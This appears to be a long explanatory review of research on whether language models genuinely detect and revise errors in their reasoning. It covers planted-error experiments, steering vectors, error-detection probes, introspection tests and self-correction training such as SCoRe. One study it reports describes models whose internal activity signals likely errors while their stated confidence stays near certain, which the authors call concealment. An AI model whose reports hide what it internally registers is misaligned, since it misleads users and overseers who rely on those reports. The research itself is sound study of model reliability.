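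But Chen and colleagues already knew that all 62 answers were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same instructions would turn right answers into wrong ones. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, turning more than about 17% of those right answers into wrong ones would outweigh the repairs, even at this high repair rate.

### Reflection without "wait"

Researchers often detect reflection by searching for keywords. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched for 17 words and phrases and found that "wait" accounted for about 97% of the reflections it detected in DeepSeek-R1's output. However, the model may be able to make the same checks without writing "wait".

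Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked a list of reflection markers in two models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They set a token's probability to zero whenever it would have completed a word on the list. The list included "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also ordinary words such as "I", "we" and "let".

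Blocking these words had mixed effects on accuracy. On a first attempt, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smaller model fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on the AIME.

When words such as "wait" were blocked, the models often kept checking their reasoning using different words. In one GSM8K response, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer. Almost all of the larger model's reflective responses on GSM8K stayed reflective when the words were blocked. Asking the model to avoid the words, without blocking them, removed much of its reflection on GSM8K, but the same request could make "wait" more frequent on MMLU-Pro. A model's use of these words and its checking can therefore vary separately.

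The accuracy results call for some caution because Yu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens. With no words blocked, the larger model scored 21.6% on the 2024 AIME in their experiment, compared with 55.6% for the same model in Wang and colleagues' tests. The limit probably cut off many attempts, so blocking words that prolong a trace might raise accuracy just by letting more attempts finish.

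Comparing models also shows that the frequency of "wait" is a poor measure of skill. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, wrote "wait" 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 96.4% of MATH-500. An older 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 89.5%.

Kou and colleagues warn that automated judges of reflection can show trends in revision opposite to those in human labels. This risk applies to the results of Yu and colleagues, who used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to classify the responses. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also used a language model, but they compared its judgements with people's on MATH-500 and found good agreement (0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

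### Larger models and hidden traces

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's own models are a weak test of DeepSeek's claim. Training raised the smallest one's score on MATH-500 from 31% to only 35%, and the largest had 8 billion parameters. They also examined GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and again found that shifts were rare and not reliably helpful. However, their paper gives R1's rate of shifts as at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. R1 also solved only a little over half of the problems in their test, compared with 97.3% of MATH-500 in DeepSeek's. Something about the set-up seems to have prevented it from working normally.

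Kang and colleagues provide better evidence on large models. They studied a 685-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, among other models, and its reflections also mostly confirmed the answer it already had. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a newer model than those in their main study, and found that it monitored its work more effectively. Later models may therefore check their work better than the counts from early 2025 suggest.

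Outside researchers often can't count the false starts and corrections in the reasoning of the leading commercial models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces. After an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a summary of its reasoning that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, and such a summary can't be used for these counts. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, including critics of the idea that these models reason, accepted that failures found in small open models may not occur in the newest commercial ones.

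## Experiments that plant errors or alter the model's internal state

In an ordinary reasoning trace, a hard problem can cause both the rethinking and the wrong answer. Researchers can separate the two by planting the mistake themselves. They start the model's trace with a few lines that contain a known error. The model continues from these lines as if it had written them, and the researchers check whether it corrects the error.

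In an open correction, the model returns to the right result in its trace before answering. In a silent recovery, the error stays in the trace, but the final answer is right. Otherwise the model carries the error through to a wrong answer. An open correction is good evidence of reflective revision, since there would have been nothing to correct without the planted error. Silent recovery is harder to interpret because the model may have detected the error without mentioning it, or the wrong line may never have influenced the answer.

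### Right answers after wrong working

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, had GPT-5 write a short opening to the reasoning for each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500. The opening sounds natural, contains an arithmetic error as early as is plausible, and ends right after it. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening gives the sum of 3 and 4 as 6. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces continued from there, calculated that 10 eggs were left, and ended its trace with $20. In the answer it then wrote for the user, it added 3 and 4 correctly, got 9 eggs left and gave the right total of $18, without mentioning the discrepancy.

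This was the most common outcome on GSM8K for the three DeepSeek-R1 models in the study, which had 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They recovered silently in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500 they recovered silently in 41% to 59%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller reasoning model from another developer, corrected the error openly in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH-500 cases. It also recovered silently in 20.1% of GSM8K cases. (For MATH-500, the paper gives its silent recovery rate as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.)

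Phan and colleagues counted a correction as open if the trace reached the right conclusion, so some of these corrections may be fresh calculations that never mention the mistake. Still, a model that simply continued every text it was given would not have reached the right result four times out of five.

Memory is another possible explanation for the silent recoveries, because GSM8K is public and a model might know that the answer to the duck problem is 18. To test this, Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new names, numbers and settings. For example, Janet's eggs became 30 oranges picked by Carlos. The R1 models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases, and Qwen3-4B in 49%, so they can't have been recalling the original answers.

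The other rival explanation is that the model solves the problem again when it writes the answer, without using its trace. Phan and colleagues tested this by varying the set-up. The table shows the silent recovery rate for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Variation | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error only | 74.0% | 53.8% |
| Trace ends immediately after the error | 80.1% | 53.8% |
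| Question hidden, so that only the trace is left | 66.8% | 46.2% |
| Answer has to begin "Based on my thinking above" | 62.6% | 32.2% |
| "Wait" added once after the error | 30.3% | 55.8% |

They conclude that the model doesn't just ignore its trace, because it still recovered when the question was hidden. But in their published example of a hidden question, the trace still contains the three eggs for breakfast, the four for muffins, the 16 collected and the price. The model could have solved the whole problem again from those numbers. The other variations fit this explanation too. Telling the model to rely on its trace made recovery less common. On GSM8K, cutting the trace short made recovery more common, and it also left less wrong working to follow.

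Many silent recoveries may therefore be repairs the model made without detecting the error. A better test would plant an error in a trace that also makes correct but unusual choices, such as counting the eggs in half-dozens. If the final answer keeps the half-dozens and changes only the faulty line, the model has repaired its working. If the half-dozens disappear too, it has probably started again.

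### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for a trace of error detection in the model's internal activity. They took 1,000 GSM8K training questions and ran each one twice, once normally and once with a planted error from which the model recovered silently. Both runs ended in the right answer. For each run they averaged the activity of one layer while the model wrote that answer, and then averaged the difference over all the questions:

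v = average of (activity with planted error − activity in the normal run)

They call v the critique vector. It is a steering vector, which means that researchers can add it to the model's activity while the model writes, and see what changes:

new activity = old activity + α × v

A positive α strengthens whatever v represents, and a negative α weakens it. To help interpret v, Phan and colleagues calculated which tokens it makes more likely. For Qwen3-4B, the top ten included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". For the largest R1 model, the top ten included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually".

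These words suggest disagreement, but v might only reflect that the trace contains an error, whether or not the model has detected it. A probe trained to tell the two kinds of run apart partly supports this concern. It labelled at least 98.6% of silent recoveries as recoveries, but it also gave that label to between 64% and 68% of the runs in which the model failed to recover. Phan and colleagues regard this as close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but it is high enough to suggest that the probe responds partly to the corrupted trace itself. A second probe, trained only on runs with planted errors, could still separate recoveries from failures fairly well. However, the activity was recorded while the model was already writing the right answer, so the difference could be a result of the correction and not its cause.

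Steering is better evidence about cause. In the ProcessBench test, a model reads a mathematical solution and has to identify the first wrong paragraph or say that there is none. Adding v raised the accuracy of all four models by about 2 points, and subtracting it lowered their accuracy by 1 to 4 points. The effects were in the same direction on Tyen and colleagues' collection of PaLM 2 mistakes. A control vector made from the word "wrong" had small effects in both directions, so v does more than introduce the idea of wrongness.

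The effect was much larger on planted errors in GSM8K. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added, and fell to just above 50% with it subtracted. On problems without planted errors, the gains were small. The largest R1 model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, which is one more problem out of 30. The vector also sometimes made a model reject correct work.

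### A signal that predicts wrong answers

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs of mistakes that models make on their own. They had models solve problems from MATH-500 and trained a probe on the models' internal activity at the end of each trace to score how likely the trace is to have reached a wrong answer.

The standard measure of such a probe is AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored about 0.95 on 200 problems it had not seen in training. For the four other models tested this way, it scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

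Qwen2.5-3B's stated confidence was much less informative. When asked to rate its confidence out of 5, it averaged 4.55 for its wrong traces and 4.87 for its correct ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally and conceal them in the text.

The probe may predict wrong answers rather than detect errors. Using only the first step of the trace, it reached 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text of that step. Many of these traces probably contained no error yet. Similarly, a student can sense that a problem is too hard before writing anything false, and that feeling would predict a wrong answer without pointing to a mistake.

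To rule out difficulty as the explanation, Yuan and colleagues had models attempt each problem five times and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong attempts had an average error score of 0.48, and its right ones 0.28. The gap was similar in two other models but only 0.05 in a fourth. In the one reasoning model they tested, right attempts scored higher than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. These comparisons used only 13 to 24 problems per model, so they are weak evidence that the probe responds to the particular attempt.

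Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the error direction from the model's activity as it writes | At best, the 7B model rose from 60% to 64%; the same strong dose cut the 3B model from 53% to 47% |
| Generate 12 answers and choose the one with the lowest error score | 62% for the 3B model, against 75% for a majority vote |
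| Ask the model to revise | Accuracy fell by 3 points when it revised everything, and rose by 1 point when it revised only wrong answers |
| Copy in internal activity from a correct attempt | The 3B model fell from 65% to 35%, and to zero when the two were mixed half and half |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer that measures a fever but can't cure it. The results don't justify so strong a conclusion. Copying activity from one text into another can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to error detection, so the collapse to zero is weak evidence about what the signal normally does. Removing the error direction in the last experiment also raised the 7B model from 33% to 47%, which is evidence against their conclusion, although the difference may be only a couple of problems.

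The conflict with Phan and colleagues' results is smaller than it looks, because the two groups built their vectors from different comparisons. Phan and colleagues compared runs in which the model overcame an error with runs in which there was nothing to overcome, so their vector may represent the act of objecting. Yuan and colleagues compared failed attempts with successful ones, so their vector may represent a signal that an attempt is going wrong. If so, removing it would remove the signal without fixing the problem.

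The errors also differed in how easily a model could fix them. A model that reads "3 + 4 = 6" can easily correct the sum once it notices the mistake, but a model that has chosen the wrong method may not know a better one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, revising only the answers known to be wrong raised the score by just one point, so even perfect detection would hardly have helped. Phan and colleagues' gains from using their vector on ordinary problems were also mostly small.

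### When the written working matters

How often a model carries an error through also depends on the problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took a model's correct multi-step solutions, altered one step in each, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They changed a number or an operation in mathematics problems and inserted a false claim in others, such as that the right option could be ruled out.

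The table gives the share of attempts in which the model carried the error through to a wrong answer. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 model (7B) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

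On easy problems, Gemma mostly got the right answer despite the altered line. On long arithmetic expressions from BIG-Bench Hard, it carried through 64.5% of altered numbers, over 16 times the rate on GSM8K. Difficulty also mattered within MMLU, where the questions all have the same format. Gemma carried through 7.5% of errors on high-school psychology questions and 53.7% on global facts questions. Across all three datasets, it carried through 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way into the working and 22.5% of those planted three-quarters of the way in.

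These results contradict LeCun's assumption that a model never recovers from an error. They also show that the recovery rate falls as problems approach the limit of what the model can solve. The results also support the less impressive explanation of Phan and colleagues' silent recoveries. If a model can solve a GSM8K problem without its written working, a wrong line in that working does little harm even if the model doesn't detect it.

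The reasoning model carried fewer errors through than the other two models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, possibly because its training taught it to check. The comparison is rough, though, because the model solved only 38.5% of the GSM8K problems in this set-up and Jia and Mu kept only its longer traces.

Jia and Mu also tried to separate open corrections from cases where the model bypassed the error, using a language model to judge each continuation. Depending on which of four differently worded instructions it received, the judge classed between 4.0% and 89.2% of the same continuations as bypassing the error. Two human annotators agreed with each other far better, and they often saw a bypass where the judge had reported a correction. Only the distinction between errors carried through and errors not carried through is reliable here. Phan and colleagues avoided this weakness by comparing the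 result in the trace with the result in the answer.

Probes in Gemma could predict which of these outcomes would follow, but steering rarely changed the outcome. Steering with a single direction had no effect. Steering with a combination of eight directions, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model would otherwise have carried the error through. These results are closer to Yuan and colleagues' than to Phan and colleagues'.

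### Doubt from outside

A model may treat an error differently when the error appears in its own text. Ken Tsui tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) by showing models the same error in two places, either in a message from the user or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models he tested, none of them reasoning models, often corrected the user's error but continued from their own. He calls this a blind spot and puts its average size at 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. So the models could usually recognise the error, but seeing it in their own text did not prompt them to. (People are also easier on their own arguments than on other people's.)

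The errors in Tsui's experiment were the model's "own" only in that they appeared in its answer. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied errors that the models had made themselves. Four models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they rated, as a percentage, their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first mistake in each solution, which gave 2,017 attempts with a known error.

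The models' stated confidence hardly changed when a mistake appeared. At the step with the first mistake, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more in 8.7% of Llama's errors and in under 2% of the other models'. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, little better than chance. Two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were also in Yuan and colleagues' study, where probes predicted wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.81. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that models contain information about their chances of being right that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

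Theron then cut off each solution just after the first mistake, replaced the model's confidence figures with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. As a control, he did the same after correct steps. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | After a mistake: 95% tag | After a mistake: 10% tag | After a correct step: 95% tag | After a correct step: 10% tag |
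|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

The low figure helped every model recover from mistakes, even though it didn't indicate what was wrong, but it also led every model to abandon correct work. Its net effect depends on how often the warning is justified. The 10% tag raised Llama's score by 10.2 points after a mistake and lowered it by 13.0 after a correct step, so an outside monitor would have to be right in more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or about 56%, of its warnings to do more good than harm.

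In a further variation, Theron told the models to re-examine their work whenever the figure fell below 50%. With a 10% tag, Llama then wrote words of reconsideration in 92.3% of continuations after a mistake and in 91.7% after a correct step. The warning caused the reflection text, and it made almost no difference whether the work so far was correct. This agrees with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models repair errors better when someone else locates them. It also means that Theron's judge, not the models, did most of the error detection in this experiment.

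### Holding on to a wrong answer

Even much stronger models do not always correct a problem after detecting it. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures or the arrangement of characters stand for a word or phrase. The researchers planted no errors at this stage. They tracked the candidate answers and the clues each model used, and noted when the model acknowledged a conflict between them. Depending on the model, 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces with an acknowledged conflict contained no effective revision afterwards.

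In the rest, the model improved its answer or its use of the clues after acknowledging a conflict, which is close to what reflective revision requires. But language models did much of the classification, and some visible traces were very short. GPT-5.5's averaged 154 characters, so most of its reasoning may have been hidden.

Guo and colleagues then altered the context of two Qwen models at points where a model had acknowledged a conflict but still favoured a wrong answer. In one version, the model continued with all its earlier reasoning. In the other, it continued with only the puzzle, the instructions and a standard summary of the clues and the conflict. Removing the earlier reasoning reduced the share of cases in which the model kept its wrong answer from 56.7% to 25.0% for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and from 47.7% to 9.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max.

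The models' earlier reasoning had therefore made them more likely to keep their wrong answers. Without it, they gave up answers more readily, but most of the new answers were also wrong. The share of right answers rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% in one model and from 11.4% to 15.9% in the other. Removing the reasoning also caused more errors in cases where the model had been right.

### Detecting a planted thought

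In all these experiments, researchers judge from the outside whether a model has detected something. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) tested whether models can report on internal states that the researcher already knows. Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to the model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, even with the most favourable settings.

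In a second experiment, which is closer to planting an error, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he also added the word's concept to Claude's internal activity before the word appeared, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. So its answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. This shows a limited ability to compare the text of its reply with what it had been about to write. It doesn't show that Claude uses this ability to check its reasoning, or that it is conscious of anything.

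### What planted errors show about natural ones

Planted errors can show that a model is able to recover from a mistake. Qwen3-4B overcomes four out of five planted errors on MATH-500, so language models don't always continue from a mistake. This result doesn't measure how often models recover from their own mistakes, and the available figures for that are much lower.

In Phan and colleagues' runs without planted errors, every model produced a wrong trace followed by a right answer less than 2% of the time. This figure understates how often the models recover, because most runs contained no error. When a GSM8K trace ended in a wrong result, the models gave the right answer about 5% to 11% of the time. The R1 models recovered far more often from planted errors, at 55% to 78%.

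The gap may have little to do with detecting errors. The largest R1 model normally gets about 94% of GSM8K problems right, so almost all planted errors are in problems it can solve, while natural errors are concentrated in the few it can't. If the model solved every problem again before answering, it would recover from most planted errors and few natural ones, without detecting either.

Natural errors also differ in kind. Some, such as "3 + 4 = 6", are obviously false on their own. But if a model misreads the question, every later line may follow correctly from the misreading, and checking the arithmetic will not reveal the mistake.

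A model may find it harder to detect an error it made itself than an identical one planted by GPT-5. When GPT-5 plants the 6, the model's internal activity may already favour 7, and the mismatch could reveal the mistake. Lindsey's experiment with the out-of-place word suggests that at least one model can use this kind of mismatch. Many natural errors would not create one, because the model's own internal activity produced them.

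Theron's study avoids some of these difficulties because it uses natural errors on problems that each model solved in some attempts and failed in others. When the models kept their own confidence figures, they recovered from between 3.0% and 21.4% of their mistakes. None of them was a reasoning model, so recovery rates could be much higher for models trained to check their work.

A closer comparison would use problems that a reasoning model solves about half the time. Researchers could copy the first wrong line from one of its failed attempts into the same point in one of its successful attempts. The model would then be able to solve the problem, and the error would be one it makes itself. If the model recovered from these lines as often as from GPT-5's, planted errors would be a fair guide to natural ones. If it recovered much less often, part of its success with GPT-5's errors would have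 come from the fact that another model wrote them.

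## Training experiments on where revision comes from

The models in the planted-error experiments had been trained on a lot of text in which people correct mistakes. People withdraw claims in forum threads, programmers explain why their first fix failed, and teachers write out common mistakes to correct them. When a model corrects a line, it could be copying these examples or applying a method of checking that it learned from them. Outsiders seldom know enough about its training data to tell which.

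Researchers who control the training text can train two models that differ only in whether that text contained mistakes followed by corrections. If a pattern learner can acquire only the wording of revision, the model trained on corrections will write more of them than the other model but won't solve more new problems. This experiment tests what a network learns, which can't be settled by proofs about what a network could represent.

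### Models trained on marked mistakes

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. A typical problem describes how the numbers of backpacks, film studios and dance studios in several schools depend on one another, and the model has to find one of those numbers. Each solution names and calculates one quantity at a time. Numbers wrap round at 23, so 17 + 13 is 7, which keeps the arithmetic easy. The problems have over 90 trillion possible solution templates, far too many to memorise.

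The usual mistake on these problems is to start on a quantity before working out the others it depends on. To teach correction, the program inserted such mistakes into the training solutions. Each mistake was the name of a quantity that couldn't be computed yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step. All the models in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so those given corrections trained on fewer problems.

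The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first two columns of figures are for problems longer than any in training, and the last is an average over all the tests.

| Training text | 23 operations (trained on up to 15) | 32 operations (trained on up to 21) | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| Mistakes inserted at a rate of 20% | 91.6 | 91.7 | 96.2 |
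| Mistakes inserted at a rate of 50% | 93.6 | 93.9 | 97.5 |
| Correct solutions, then light fine-tuning on corrections | 63–79 | 72–88 | 85–93 |
| Correct solutions, then full training on as many tokens of corrections | 88.3 | 95.6 | 96.9 |

These models learned to correct mistakes only by predicting the next token. They can't have copied the corrections from their training data, since the test problems were new and longer than the training problems. They also made mistakes less often than the training solutions did. At a mistake rate of 20%, a training solution with 20 steps contains about five mistakes, but the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. It went back much more often in solutions that ended up wrong, which suggests that it used the marker when it was having difficulty.

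The accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain came from going back, because reading which steps are premature could also teach a model to avoid them. Ye and colleagues tested a variation that supports this explanation. They inserted pretend mistakes by copying in the name of a later step from the same solution, whether or not that step was premature. At a rate of 10%, these false corrections raised average accuracy to 95.5%, slightly more than real ones did at that rate. At 50%, they cut it to 74.6%. Because the corrections were often unjustified, a model could hardly have learned to recognise faults from them, but it could have learned not to skip ahead.

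The models trained only on correct solutions also learned part of the skill. Ye and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a quantity was ready to compute, and it was right 99% of the time. When the model had just named a quantity too early, the probe detected the error about 60% of the time. These models had seen no examples of anyone noticing a mistake. They presumably developed the signal because it helps predict the next step of a correct solution.

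The drop from 99% to 60% also helps explain why models recover from planted errors more easily than from their own. A model tends to make mistakes where its internal signal is unreliable, so the signal is least useful for catching the model's own mistakes. An earlier study in the same series, Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that some mistakes are visible in the model's internal activity before it writes the first step.

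Detecting errors didn't help much on its own. When software deleted every step that the probe flagged and had the model try again, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. Light fine-tuning, which adds a small number of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, also gave little or no benefit. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting errors is a separate skill from solving problems and detecting errors, and that a model should learn it in pretraining.

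*Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) reports the same contrast outside human language. Its models predict peptides, short chains of amino acids. Pretraining with inserted errors and a correction marker improved their precision on proteins from all nine species tested, whereas models trained with the marker only during fine-tuning never used it. In one example, a model wrote the letter for arginine, then the marker, then the letter for lysine, the correct amino acid. One version kept its original prediction after about two-thirds of its markers.

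Both studies supplied the corrections and used one narrow type of task. They show that a network can learn from examples to correct mistakes in sequences it has never seen, but not that it can correct kinds of mistakes that were missing from the examples.

### Recovery during ordinary pretraining

Mistakes aren't neatly marked in the text chatbots learn from. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI looked for correction in models trained on ordinary text, without reinforcement learning. It used OLMo-2, an open project whose developers publish copies of their models from many stages of pretraining. Essential AI tested 40 of these copies, with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, on six sets of problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

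Each prompt contained a line of reasoning that led to a wrong answer, usually followed by "Wait,". In one version another model had planted the error, and in the other the reasoning was the tested model's own failed attempt. Of the 240 combinations of model copy and problem set, 231 showed recovery from another model's error and 154 showed recovery from the tested model's own.

This standard is very easy to meet, because a combination counted if the model recovered at least once, even on a set of 9,070 problems. The paper also describes the second result as self-correction in 64.2% of task attempts, but that figure is the share of combinations (154 of 240), and the share of attempts could be far smaller. Every correct answer also counted as reflection, even if the model had ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch.

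The trend over training is better evidence. With planted errors, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of computation spent on pretraining. The correlation with the logarithm of that amount was between 0.70 and 0.84, depending on the problem set. Most of the gains came from answers that openly acknowledged an error. With the models' own errors, open acknowledgement also became more common, but accuracy rose much less consistently, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.69. Pretraining seems to have taught these models to admit a mistake more reliably than to fix one. (The second test was harder by design, since it used only questions that every copy of a given size had failed.)

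Some of the acknowledgements describe a specific fault, so they fit the problem in a way that a bare "wait" doesn't. After reading only 38 billion tokens, a small fraction of its training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote that 42.6 was not a whole number and began the problem again. Another copy wrote that the reasoning had left out a cow.

Essential AI also varied the prompt. The models did better after "Wait," than after no prompt, and better still after an admission that they had made a mistake. When "Wait," led a model to acknowledge an error, it did about as well as when the prompt contained the admission. But every line of reasoning in the test was wrong, so objecting was always correct, and the test can't show whether the models objected because of the error. Theron found that a warning of low confidence led to reconsideration as often after correct steps as after incorrect ones.

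*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives an example of the same ambiguity in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Partway through answering a question about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "awkward silence" between asterisks, and then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The published excerpt shows no error before this point. A language model's output has no silences, so the model must have taken the phrase from human writing. But the formula it then gave for the number of entries in the first n rows was correct.

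The same study found a reason to doubt that longer responses show that reinforcement learning has taught a model to reflect, since some of the extra text may come from the training formula. The method DeepSeek used divides each response's reward or penalty by its length. If two wrong answers both carry a penalty of 1, a 100-token answer is penalized 0.01 per token and a 1,000-token answer only 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When the researchers removed this bias, wrong answers became substantially shorter and accuracy didn't suffer.

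### Why only one of two models improved

If pretraining supplies the beginnings of revision, models with different pretraining should respond differently to the same reward. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compared two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both learned by reinforcement learning to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

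From the start, Qwen checked results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama, which rarely did either. Qwen did both increasingly as it improved. To find out whether this difference mattered, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama before reinforcement learning on a small set of worked examples, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to include checking, backtracking and other strategies. Llama then improved at least as much as Qwen.

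Two controls make the result convincing. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the benefit didn't come from extra computation. Examples that all ended in wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct ones, so Llama must have gained from the pattern of work they showed rather than from their solutions. Training with the reward then adapted this pattern to the game. It strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened two other strategies that the examples had also shown, breaking a problem into parts and working backwards from the target.

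Qwen's wording changed in a similar way. Early in training, it wrote out its checks, for instance that 8 × 35 is 280 and too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found a solution, without commenting on the failures. The useful behaviour continued after the language of checking disappeared, which suggests that Qwen had learned more than the language.

Countdown makes checking unusually easy, though, because the question gives the target, and comparing a result with it reveals every failed attempt. A player can try another combination without finding a fault in any earlier reasoning. The study doesn't show that either model would notice a misread question or a false assumption.

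Gandhi and colleagues also changed Llama's training data. They used a larger model to sort mathematical web pages by whether the pages contained the relevant strategies, and to rewrite both groups in the same format. Each group came to 8.3 million tokens. After further pretraining on the pages with the strategies and reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama did about as well as Qwen. When the pages without the strategies were used instead, it improved only a little. Both versions were given the same amount of additional mathematical text, so the strategies probably made the difference. But both had already had Llama's normal pretraining, which would have included many examples of people revising their work.

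### Rewarding the change between attempts

Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the final answer and let checking develop if it helped, whereas Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) rewarded improvement directly in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SCoRe, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to answer a mathematics problem and then answer it again after a warning that there might be an error. The model received no feedback on whether its first answer was right.

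Kumar and colleagues first tried training the model to imitate corrections. The repair and spoil rates in the table are calculated from the shares they published. "Steady examples" are pairs in which both answers are right.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
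| The same, plus steady examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| The same, plus steady examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Imitation taught the model either to change too much or to leave nearly everything alone. What the model learned from other models' mistakes also transferred poorly to its own. In a parallel programming experiment, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired a fixed set of another model's faulty programs almost as well with imitation training (59.8%) as with SCoRe (60.6%). But when it reviewed its own programs, the imitation-trained version's score fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe-trained version's rose by 12.2.

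Ordinary reinforcement learning had a different problem. A model can earn the same reward by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and then changing nothing. The models that Kumar and colleagues trained in this way settled on the second strategy. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards good second answers while holding the first answers close to what the untrained model would write, so that there are mistakes to practise on. The second rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second one:

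bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

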